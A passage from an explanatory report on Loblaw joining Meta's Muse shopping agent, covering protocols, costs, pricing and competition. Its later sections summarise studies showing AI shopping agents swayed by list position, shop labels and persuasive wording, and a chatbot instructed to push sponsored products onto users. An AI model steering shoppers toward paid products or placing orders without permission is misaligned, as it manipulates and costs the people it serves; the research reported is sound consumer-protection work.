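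Loblaw does use UCP, but for Google. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Loblaw Companies connects with Google to give Canadians new way to shop* quotes Steinberg saying the Google integration rests on Loblaw's "early adoption" of the protocol. UCP was still rare in May, when Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found UCP files on 26, according to PPC Land. That month, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* was still promising Canadians the checkout "in the coming months".

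#### Does Muse use one of these protocols?

Neither Meta nor Loblaw has said that the Loblaw connector uses either protocol, but there are some hints that it uses UCP. Meta joined the protocol's technical council in April, and Kaziukėnas, who inspected Muse's code in September, thought its payments to Shopify stores "most likely" ran on UCP. Loblaw had also already done much of the necessary work for Google.

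The Loblaw connector may be a custom link, like the first ones Meta built with other companies. A grocery checkout is harder to standardize than one for shampoo, because it has to handle chicken that costs more after weighing, two-hour delivery slots and substitutes for out-of-stock items. Loblaw's own system already handles all of this, so a custom link to it may have been quicker.

Meta is also designing a protocol. In *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Meta is working with Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, on a standard that will handle logins and let businesses see what personal agents do on their sites. Meta says anyone will be able to use the standard. It was still under development in October, so the Loblaw connector probably didn't use it at first.

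Shoppers won't notice whether the connector follows a shared standard or is a custom link, but the choice matters to Loblaw. With a shared standard, Loblaw can join the next assistant cheaply and leave Muse without wasting much work. A custom link is useful only while the deal with Meta lasts.

### The case for selling this way

Loblaw explained its ChatGPT and Google deals in a post, writing that millions of Canadians use ChatGPT to explore menu ideas and that "we're simply meeting many customers where they are already". This makes sense for food, because the choice of a recipe determines most of the shopping list. If a family chooses mushroom pasta in a chat, the shop whose mushrooms appear beside the recipe has an advantage over one whose website they would have to open.

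Jo-Ann McArthur, president of Nourish Food Marketing, told Castanet that many people still find it hard to decide what's for dinner, and that helping them can build loyalty. Retail Insider also expected larger orders, because people who start with a meal plan tend to buy the ingredients for several meals at once. Both comments date from the ChatGPT launch, when there could not have been much evidence for either.

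A connector may also be a cheap way to find new customers. Loblaw already has the product data, stores and delivery service, so the main extra cost is building and maintaining the link. To use invented figures, if that cost $500,000 a year and Loblaw normally spent $30 on advertising and discounts to win an online customer, the connector would pay for itself with about 16,700 new customers a year. Only people who would not otherwise have shopped at Loblaw count towards that total, which excludes regular PC Express customers who switch to Muse.

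How well this works for Loblaw depends partly on how many Canadians use Muse, which Meta hasn't disclosed. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported in September that the app had reached the top of the US App Store. But Apple's Canadian store still didn't carry Muse in early November, which would make it much harder for the agent to spread among Canadian iPhone owners.

Finally, agents will visit shops whether or not the shops invite them. Muse can use a website through its browser, and many site owners dislike this. Hutchinson gives examples of an agent refreshing a page 500 times a minute to be first to a new product, and thousands of agents crashing a site by arriving at once. To site owners, an agent that types card details into a form also "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years", the agentic commerce writer Brent Peterson told other readers of Kaziukėnas's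 analysis.

A shop can block AI agents, tolerate them, or give them official access. Amazon blocked Muse, while Shopify opened its merchants' stores to it, according to *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026). Amazon can refuse because so many people already start their shopping there. Loblaw is strong in Canadian groceries, but a shopper who can't get its products through an agent has other supermarkets nearby.

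### The case against

Loblaw's biggest loss may be its direct relationship with the customer. In its own app, Loblaw can see which products people look at, what they take out of the basket and where they give up. It can suggest a dessert, show a points offer and sell brands advertising space next to the search results. Through Muse, it may get little more than the finished order.

The shopper may also come to think of Muse as the place to buy groceries and of Loblaw as the company that delivers them. Changing supermarkets usually means installing another app, setting up an account and finding the usual products again. If several supermarkets join Muse, the shopper might only have to ask it to try another store. Loyalty points would give shoppers a reason to stay with Loblaw, but only if Muse orders earn them, which Loblaw hasn't confirmed.

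Other Canadian supermarkets may well join Muse. Business Quarter counts 14 retail and travel companies in Muse's British launch, and three of them, Sainsbury's, Ocado and Marks & Spencer, sell groceries. If the same happens in Canada, Loblaw's head start will be short, and supermarkets will find it harder to stay out. Each could then end up paying for a connector just to keep the customers it already had.

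Retail Insider also warned in February that Loblaw was making itself dependent on an outside platform, which could influence how it markets its stores and finds customers. That platform was ChatGPT, but Canadians have good reason to apply the warning to Meta. In August 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada because of a law that would have made it pay publishers. News organizations that had spent years building an audience on those platforms lost it within weeks. The dispute wasn't about groceries, but it showed that Meta is willing to withdraw a service in Canada when it dislikes the terms.

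Loblaw is less exposed than those publishers were. Most of its customers shop in stores, and it has promised to keep offering its other channels. It also sells through three competing assistants, so it could lose one without losing its whole AI business. But if one assistant came to supply, say, a third of its online orders, Loblaw would find it hard to refuse a new fee.

Another risk is that shoppers may blame Loblaw for Muse's mistakes. If Muse ordered $200 of groceries without permission, the card charge would probably carry Loblaw's name. In a survey for Okta, which sells login and identity software, 71 percent of Canadians said they would abandon retail apps over unauthorized AI actions, according to Retail Insider. Okta has a commercial interest in that worry, and people often say they will leave a company and then stay.

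### Walmart's own assistant

Walmart has focused in Canada on its own assistant, Sparky, which opened to Canadians on 29 October in English and French on Walmart's website and app. Rivett (2026) explains in *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* that shoppers can describe what they need in ordinary language, and that Sparky suggests and compares products, summarizes customer reviews and helps make a list within a budget. Sparky is due to offer recipe ideas later, so for now Muse helps more with meal planning.

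| | Loblaw in Muse | Walmart's Sparky |
|---|---|---|
| Where the shopper starts | Meta's agent | Walmart's website or app |
| Who sees the conversation | Meta | Walmart |
| Who can change the assistant | Meta | Walmart |
| Who can reach people who aren't already visiting the store | Loblaw, through Muse's users | Not Walmart, unless it attracts them some other way |
| Who pays to build the assistant | Meta, while Loblaw pays for its side of the link | Walmart |

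Walmart keeps control, but Sparky can help only people who have already decided to visit Walmart, not someone who asks a general assistant for dinner ideas. Loblaw can reach people who haven't chosen a store yet, but it has little say in what happens when they do.

Walmart doesn't rely only on its own assistant, though. It helped Google develop UCP. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) describes Walmart as deciding which of its products Muse can choose from, so Walmart evidently supplies Meta's agent too, probably in the United States. Loblaw could also combine its own assistant with sales through other companies' AI if it built one on Shakudo's platform. The two retailers' strategies may look much more alike in a year.

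### How Meta may earn from purchases

Meta has said it is exploring commerce as a source of revenue for Muse, and a commission on each purchase would be the obvious way to earn it. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has announced a commission on Loblaw orders, and the arrangement may be free for now. Meta could also charge for the connector, take a share of payment fees, or hope that shopping persuades people to buy a Muse subscription.

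Even a small commission would hurt a grocer. In the third quarter of 2025, Loblaw made a profit of $794 million on revenue of about $19.4 billion, or roughly 4 percent. At that rate, it earns about $6 on a $150 order, and a 2 percent commission would cost it $3, half of that profit. The profit on an online grocery order may be lower, because the 4 percent is an average across food, pharmacy and everything else, and Loblaw also has to pay someone to pick and pack the order.

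Loblaw could cover a commission by raising its prices on Muse, charging a higher delivery fee or asking brands to contribute. It could also accept the loss on customers it wouldn't otherwise have had. If half the people ordering through Muse were new customers, a 2 percent commission on all orders would equal 4 percent of the sales to new customers, or about all the profit on them. If nearly all were existing customers, Loblaw would mostly be paying Meta for sales it would have made anyway.

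Loblaw's orders would earn Meta very little. AllMind's *Earnings call transcript* puts Loblaw's online sales for 2025 at more than C$4.5 billion. If every online customer moved to Muse, a 2% fee would earn Meta about C$90 million a year. Meta reported US$59.36 billion in advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026, so its ads earn that much in less than three hours. Meta probably cares less about a fee from any one shop than about having many shops, so that people get used to buying through Muse. It could charge fees later, once the shops need the orders.

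### What the November results reveal

Loblaw published its third-quarter results on 19 November, the day after the Muse launch. They include no Muse orders because the quarter ended on 10 October (BNN Bloomberg, *Grocery and drugstore retailer Loblaw reports Q3 profit and sales up*, 2026). Google's checkout hadn't opened either. Of the three, only the ChatGPT app, which had been running for eight months, could have affected the figures.

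Loblaw's online sales grew 17 percent, according to an interview with its chief financial officer, Richard Dufresne, on BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). They had grown 18 percent a year earlier, before the ChatGPT app existed, so the app didn't produce a visible jump. It may still have helped a little, since growth might have slowed more without it.

Outsiders couldn't detect a modest success in a total this large. If the app brought in, hypothetically, 5,000 extra orders a week at $120 each, it would add about $31 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Loblaw's online sales in 2025. Bad weather or a delivery promotion can easily change online growth by that much.

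Dufresne said that Loblaw's best customers shop both online and in stores, which is a reason for the company to add more ways to order. But people who buy a lot of groceries have more occasions to try both, so giving light shoppers another way to order won't necessarily make them buy more. BNN Bloomberg's other key points from the interview concern discount stores, household budgets and pharmacy sales, not orders placed through AI.

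Walmart Canada's online sales rose 36 percent in its own third quarter, twice Loblaw's rate (Rivett, 2026, *Walmart Canada E-Commerce Sales Jump 36%*). Walmart's assistant, Sparky, can't explain much of that growth, because it was available for only the last three days of the quarter, which ended on 31 October, and online sales had already grown by more than 30 percent in each of the previous three quarters. Walmart also spent heavily on lower prices, and its operating income fell. Low prices are a likelier explanation, especially since Dufresne reports that Loblaw's own customers are moving to discount stores.

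### Do people who start an order finish it?

Loblaw hasn't published how often people who fill a basket in ChatGPT go on to pay for it. This would be the most useful number for judging the February app and guessing whether payment inside Muse will make a difference. Online shoppers in general abandon most baskets they start, often because they were only looking.

If Loblaw does publish a rate, how it defines that rate will matter. For example, of 1,000 people who ask the app for a meal plan, 300 might put products in a basket, 180 might continue to PC Express, and 90 might pay.

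| What Loblaw might count | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asked for a meal plan | 90 ÷ 1,000 | 9% |
| Everyone who filled a basket | 90 ÷ 300 | 30% |
| Everyone who reached PC Express | 90 ÷ 180 | 50% |

All three rates describe the same 90 orders. In this invented example, 120 people leave between the basket and PC Express, and payment inside the assistant could get some of them to complete their orders. It wouldn't do that for the 700 who only wanted a recipe. Some of those people will buy the ingredients in one of Loblaw's stores that evening, but the app wouldn't be credited with those sales.

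People may abandon a purchase in Muse because they don't want to connect an account or give their payment details to a new agent, and the approval card gives them one more chance to say no. A higher completion rate would be good for Loblaw only if the orders were also right, since an order for six kilograms of apples placed by mistake still counts as a completed purchase.

### What the surveys tell us

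Surveys suggest that Canadians are open to AI help with shopping. In October, Google and Angus Reid surveyed 1,057 Canadians, and 59 percent of holiday shoppers said they planned to use an AI tool for their shopping this season. Toneguzzi reports that people use these tools to get ideas, compare prices and features, find deals and set up products after buying them. The 59 percent would therefore include someone who planned to ask a chatbot for gift ideas and then buy the gift in a mall.

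The result is weak evidence of whether people would let an agent buy their groceries. Google also had a new checkout to promote, and people don't always do what they plan. It would be more useful to ask people whether they had paid for food through an assistant in the past month and whether they would do it again.

Baymard's survey of US online shoppers similarly found that people want AI to help them shop but not to fix their problems, according to Retail Insider. Sixty percent of respondents also lose confidence in a product when the shop shows it with AI-generated images. These findings give Loblaw a reason to use real product photos in Muse and make its customer service easy to find there. The survey covered Americans' online shopping in general, so it can't show how many Canadians will use Muse for their weekly groceries.

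### Do AI assistants make people buy more?

In February, Walmart's managers told investors that American customers who used Sparky placed orders about 35 percent larger on average than those who didn't. Rivett points out that this doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, and that Walmart hasn't released comparable figures for Canada.

People who choose to use Sparky may differ from those who don't. For example, a parent planning a birthday party for 15 children has good reason to ask for help, while someone who needs milk and bread will just type "milk". The parent's order would be bigger even without Sparky.

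This alone could produce the whole 35 percent. In the following example, each of 1,000 orders is either large ($140) or small ($60), and Sparky doesn't increase the value of any of them.

| | Large orders | Small orders | Total value | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Sparky | 120 | 80 | $21,600 | $108 |
| Without Sparky | 200 | 600 | $64,000 | $80 |

The average order with Sparky is 35 percent larger ($108 ÷ $80 = 1.35) because people used it for more of the big orders. Walmart's real figure could come from this kind of difference, from Sparky persuading people to buy more, or from both. Walmart has not released anything that separates the two effects.

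Larger orders don't always mean more spending. A family that replaces two $70 orders with one $140 order doubles its order size but spends the same amount. Something similar may have happened in Loblaw's stores last quarter, with no AI involved. Customers made fewer trips and spent more on each, but food sales in established stores rose only 0.6 percent.

Walmart could find out by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend over several months. It would have to count everyone offered Sparky, including those who ignored it, because leaving them out would bring back the original problem. It should also subtract returns and refunds.

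Loblaw would find this harder with Muse, because Meta decides who gets the agent. But Loblaw chooses which banners take part, so it could open some stores to Muse a few months before similar ones and compare how total sales, in store and online, changed in each group. That would also show whether orders through Muse were new business or had only moved from PC Express.

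## Could it change which brands people buy and what they pay?

Muse will probably change which brands some people buy, because it chooses one product for the basket when a shop would show them dozens. It is harder to predict whether they will pay more or less. Muse could save them money by comparing prices for every item, or waste it by reordering the same brands without checking alternatives. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has published data on what Muse users buy, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other AI agents.

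### From a full shelf to one product

A large supermarket may stock 40 pasta sauces. A shopper in the aisle sees many of them within seconds, including new brands and sale tags. Someone who asks Muse for pasta sauce may see only the one it picked, and would have to ask about the other 39 in Loblaw's catalogue.

*Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for shopping other than groceries. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, ran 50 prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account. For a typical prompt, Muse found about 60 products in Meta's own catalogue and four on other websites, then showed the shopper six. Four of the six usually came from the websites, so Muse showed nearly everything it found there but only about one in 30 of the catalogue products. Profound calls the test small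 and exploratory.

Profound also says it obtained Muse's shopping instructions on 25 September. They begin with saving the shopper money. Muse then discards products that don't fit the request, look low in quality, or cost much more or much less than usual. The top five results must come from well-known merchants or websites. These instructions date from almost two months before Loblaw joined, and Meta may have changed them since.

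The rule about merchants would make little difference within Loblaw's catalogue, where Loblaw is the merchant. The price filter could matter more. If Muse applies it to groceries, it might remove an unusually cheap sauce as well as an overpriced one, and a family on a tight budget may want the cheap one.

### What remembered brands could cost

Meta promotes Muse's memory for brand preferences as a convenience, and it may well be one for coffee or shampoo. Many people care much less about the brand of their flour or tinned tomatoes. Muse could also wrongly treat a single purchase as a preference, for example if a parent buys a brand of crackers once because it is on sale.

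Suppose a family would spend $200 a week on groceries if it always chose the cheaper of two similar products. For a third of that, or $66.67, Muse instead orders remembered brands that cost 10 percent more. The family pays an extra $6.67 a week, or about $347 a year. If the $200 already includes the more expensive brands, and a third of it is spent on them, the extra cost is about $315 a year.

Muse wouldn't cause all of the extra $347, because a family that has bought the same brands for years is already paying it. Muse adds to the bill only when the family would otherwise have switched brands, perhaps because another was on sale. If that would have happened one week in four, Muse would cost the family about $87 a year.

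Repeat orders could also make it easier for brands to raise prices, because shoppers may not notice the increase. If a jar goes up from $5.00 to $5.50, a shopper in a store can see it beside others that still cost $5.00. A shopper reordering a basket of 40 items sees only the familiar product and a total that is 50 cents higher.

Shoppers can prevent much of this with a clear instruction, such as "Always buy our usual coffee. For everything else, choose the lowest price per 100 g and tell me if our usual brand costs more."

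### How AI agents choose products

If the shopper doesn't name a brand, the choice depends on the model and on how the shop presents its products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock online shop. The researchers asked AI models to choose one of eight products for a typical person. Product types ranged from toothpaste and toilet paper to washing machines. For each type, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

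The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The price figures are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 10 percent | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
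| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models preferred cheaper products about as strongly as human shoppers do, but a recommendation from the shop easily outweighed a small price difference. All three models also favoured products in the top row, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of that row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

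Some models also missed savings. When the listings were identical except that one cost 1 percent less, which is only five cents on a $5 jar, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one in about a quarter of trials. Newer models did better, and a 10 percent discount led to far fewer mistakes.

#### The first offer

Microsoft researchers found a stronger bias when sellers' agents sent offers one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers' agents dealing with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever took the third. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price.

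More choice didn't help these agents either. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by about 4 percent with GPT-4o and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Even if Muse has access to Loblaw's whole catalogue, it may consider only a small part of it.

#### Price, brand and wording

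Models can also differ in how much they spend. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. In the tasks with two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while the small model Phi-4 Mini averaged $393 for the same choices. Five models, all fairly small, chose whichever hotel came first at least 88 percent of the time.

Eleven of the 23 models that compared the hotels preferred all five big chains to a similar independent hotel. The number fell to seven once Kireyev took the neighbourhood into account. If grocery agents behave the same way, a small local sauce maker could lose out to a famous brand of the same quality and price.

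A few added words in a product description can also lead an AI model to choose a more expensive product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) showed models two equivalent products, one with an added phrase such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six of the phrases led models to choose the product almost every time when prices were equal. Cancelling out the effect of these phrases took price increases of 1.6 to 21.4 percent, which would be 8 cents to $1.07 on a $5 jar of sauce.

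Brands have a reason to look for wording that appeals to shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite product descriptions for this purpose. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one increased how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose a toilet paper by about 15 percentage points.

### Do these results apply to Muse?

The general patterns probably apply to Muse, but the exact numbers don't, because none of these four experiments tested Muse and most used models that are now a year or more old. Newer models should miss fewer discounts, since error rates fell from one version to the next. They won't necessarily all choose cheap products, though. Kireyev found that more capable models were more consistent, but that some leaned towards price and others towards quality.

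A product's position in the list is likely to affect whether Muse picks it, even though Muse gets product data through a connector. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with the web page replaced by a plain ranked list of product data, which is probably close to what Loblaw sends Muse. The models still favoured certain positions in the list. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

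The choices can change even if neither Loblaw nor the shopper does anything. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Meta's planned switch from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder could also change which sauce Muse orders.

The experiments may overstate the effect. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) points out, Allouah and colleagues treat the agent as the final decision-maker, whereas Muse shoppers approve the basket. They can still reject the sauce, although they may not know what else was available.

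The most direct evidence on Meta's model comes from another Profound test, of Muse Spark and ChatGPT. *How does personal context change LLM responses?* compared 2,240 shopping answers and found that details about users' work, hobbies and equipment changed the products recommended, even when users hadn't stated a product preference. Muse might therefore recommend an expensive high-protein pasta to a parent who has mentioned training for a marathon. Profound sells services to brands that worry about such results, so independent tests would be useful.

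### Loblaw's advertising and own labels

#### Loblaw Advance

Loblaw also earns money from the brands it stocks through its advertising business, Loblaw Advance. It sells retail media, which is advertising that uses a retailer's own data to choose the audience and measure sales. A sauce maker can pay to appear near the top of the results when people search for pasta sauce on a Loblaw website. Loblaw can then use PC Optimum records to see how many of those shoppers bought the sauce.

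Meta says Muse carries no advertising, but that statement doesn't cover how Loblaw orders the products it sends to Muse. If the connector uses the same search system as Loblaw's website, a product that a brand paid to promote could appear at the top of the list, with or without a "sponsored" label.

A brand would still gain a lot by paying for a better position, even with a "sponsored" label. In the mock shop, moving a product from the bottom corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of being picked by Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.5 percent to around 25 percent. The label would lower that by only two or three percentage points, and the shopper might never see it because Muse reads the list for them.

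Loblaw's release, as carried by Les News Eco, doesn't mention advertising or product ranking. There is no public evidence that brands can pay to influence Muse, but neither Loblaw nor Meta has ruled it out for the connector. Loblaw could settle this by saying whether payments affect which products Muse receives or their order.

#### President's Choice and No Name

Loblaw also sells its own brands, mainly President's Choice and the cheaper No Name. Grocers usually keep a larger share of the price on store brands than on national brands, so Loblaw has a reason to want Muse to choose them. Loblaw could list them first, describe them more fully or mark them as recommended. It hasn't said whether it does any of this.

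Switching to Loblaw's own brands could help or hurt shoppers. If Muse replaces a $5.50 branded sauce with a similar No Name sauce at $3.50, the shopper saves $2.00 and Loblaw may still earn more. But the shopper overpays if Muse chooses a President's Choice sauce over an equally good, cheaper one because of how Loblaw presented it. Shoppers could check for this by asking Muse for the cheapest alternative and its price per 100 ml, provided that Muse searches properly.

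#### When an assistant tries to persuade

An assistant can influence shoppers much more when it is told to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How people chose a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
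|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so labels may offer shoppers little protection. The top two rows show that listing the sponsored books first had little effect on people who chose for themselves, but product order strongly affected the AI agents in the mock shop. The comparison is loose because the products and pages differed, but it suggests that the order in which Loblaw lists products matters more when Muse chooses.

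Nobody has reported that Muse has instructions to promote particular groceries, but Meta's plans for earning money could still affect which ones it chooses. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Mark Zuckerberg wants to bring in transaction fees and subscriptions sooner. If Meta charged the same percentage fee on every product, it would have little reason to favour one sauce over another at the same price. If some brands or shops paid a higher rate, Meta would have a reason to favour them.

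### Are prices in Muse the same as in the store?

Loblaw hasn't said whether prices in Muse match those in its stores or on PC Express. Grocery prices on outside delivery apps are often higher than on the shelf. A shopper can check by putting the same ten products in a Muse basket and a PC Express basket, for the same store and at the same time, and comparing each price. The comparison should include delivery and service fees, which can make an order more expensive even when every item price matches.

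Loyalty offers can matter as much as prices. PC Optimum members can redeem 10,000 points for $10, so an offer of 2,000 points on a bag of coffee is worth $2. If a family usually earns $6 in points on a $200 weekly shop and Muse orders earn none, it loses $312 a year, almost as much as the remembered brands cost in the earlier example.

Muse also has to handle offers such as "two for $7". It may buy one jar for $4 because the recipe needs only one, or buy two when the family won't use both. Some discount stores match a competitor's advertised price at the till, but Loblaw hasn't said whether Muse customers can ask for that.

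### Can Muse compare grocers?

Loblaw is the only Canadian grocer known to have a connector, so for now Muse can compare Loblaw's own chains with each other more easily than with rivals. This could still save money. If No Frills and Zehrs both take part and deliver to the shopper, Muse could price the same basket at each. The shopper may have to ask for this comparison, because the process starts with choosing a store.

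For other grocers, Muse has to use its browser, which is slower and more prone to errors. The instructions Rijo describes also limit Muse to three merchant sites per request by default. Some shops block it entirely, and MBI Deep Dives' *Why Muse May Never Need Ads* (2026) noted in October that the dispute over Amazon's block was unresolved. Walmart's Sparky works on Walmart's own website and app, so a Canadian with both assistants could still have trouble telling which grocer is cheaper.

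#### A concentrated market

Canadians already have few large grocers to choose from. The federal Competition Bureau's 2023 report, *Canada Needs More Grocery Competition*, found that Loblaw, Sobeys, Metro, Costco and Walmart accounted for more than three-quarters of food sales. Loblaw, Sobeys and Metro, the three that are Canadian-owned, together reported more than $100 billion in sales and $3.6 billion in profit in 2022. The shares may have changed slightly since then, but the same five companies still dominate.

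The Bureau also found that the big grocers' gross margins on food, the share of the price left after paying for the goods, had risen by one or two percentage points in five years. One percentage point of $100 billion in annual sales is $1 billion, so even a small increase in competition could save shoppers a lot of money.

If Muse sends more shoppers to Loblaw because no other Canadian grocer has a connector, the grocery market could become more concentrated. The effect will be tiny unless many people buy groceries through Muse, and it would fade if Sobeys or Metro added connectors.

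### Could Loblaw charge Muse users different prices?

In algorithmic pricing, software sets or recommends prices, for example by lowering the price of strawberries as they near their best-before date. Personalised pricing means charging people different prices based on information about them. Loyalty offers already do something similar, since two people can pay the same price at the till and receive different numbers of points.

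An AI agent could make personalised prices easier to set and harder to notice. If Muse shares a customer's $45 limit for dinner with a shop, the shop has less reason to offer the same food for $38. It would be safer for Muse to compare prices without sharing the budget. Neither Meta nor Loblaw has said what Muse sends to the shop, and nothing published suggests that Loblaw charges Muse users personalised prices.

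In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a U.S. study in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. Some saw prices up to 23 percent higher than others did for the same product at the same store. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests, not personal data, and it ended those tests later that month.

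Canada has no general federal ban on personalised pricing, but existing laws cover some cases. The Competition Act prohibits misleading price claims, and since December 2023 it has listed excessive and unfair selling prices among the practices that can count as abuse by a dominant company. Privacy law limits how a grocer can use personal data to set a price. Quebec also requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. The Competition Bureau opened a public consultation on algorithmic pricing in June 2025, and Manitoba's government promised that autumn to act against stores that use personal data to charge customers different prices.

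Two people in a household can run a simple check by each asking their own Muse agent for the same ten products, from the same store and at the same time. A difference could come from a loyalty offer or a random test, so it wouldn't prove that Loblaw had used personal data, but it would be a good reason to ask Loblaw for an explanation.

### Could Muse make groceries cheaper?

Muse could also make grocers compete harder, because it can make comparisons that most people don't have time for. In this invented example, three shops sell a similar pasta sauce.

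| Shop | Jar | Price | Price per 100 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ml | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| B | 650 ml | $4.55 | $0.70 |
| C | 900 ml | $5.40 | $0.60 |

The jar with the lowest price is the most expensive per 100 ml. Quebec is the only province that requires shops to display unit prices, and the Competition Bureau has recommended that the others consider similar rules. Muse could calculate unit prices in any province, for 40 products at once, and take into account whether the family will finish a 900 ml jar.

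The savings on a whole basket could be larger. If a week's groceries cost $200 at one shop and $188 at another that charges $4 more for delivery, switching saves $8 a week, or $416 a year. If enough customers switched, the first shop would have a reason to lower its prices, which would also help people who don't use Muse.

For this to happen, rival grocers would have to give Muse their full prices, including fees and member discounts, and keep them up to date. Britain is closer to this because three grocers there have joined Muse. Business Quarter says British shoppers can compare offers, but it doesn't describe a comparison of the same basket at all three. Such a test would help show what Canadians could expect if other grocers join.

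Muse would also have to wait for every shop's price instead of taking the first acceptable one. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three businesses that best matched each request, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for the businesses themselves, as Muse does when it looks beyond its connectors.

For Muse to lower grocery prices, shoppers would have to let it change brands and stores, and Meta would have to earn the same whichever store got the order. Even then, prices might not fall much. If grocers can see each other's prices through similar tools and match a discount within minutes, the first one to cut prices gains few customers and has less reason to cut them again.
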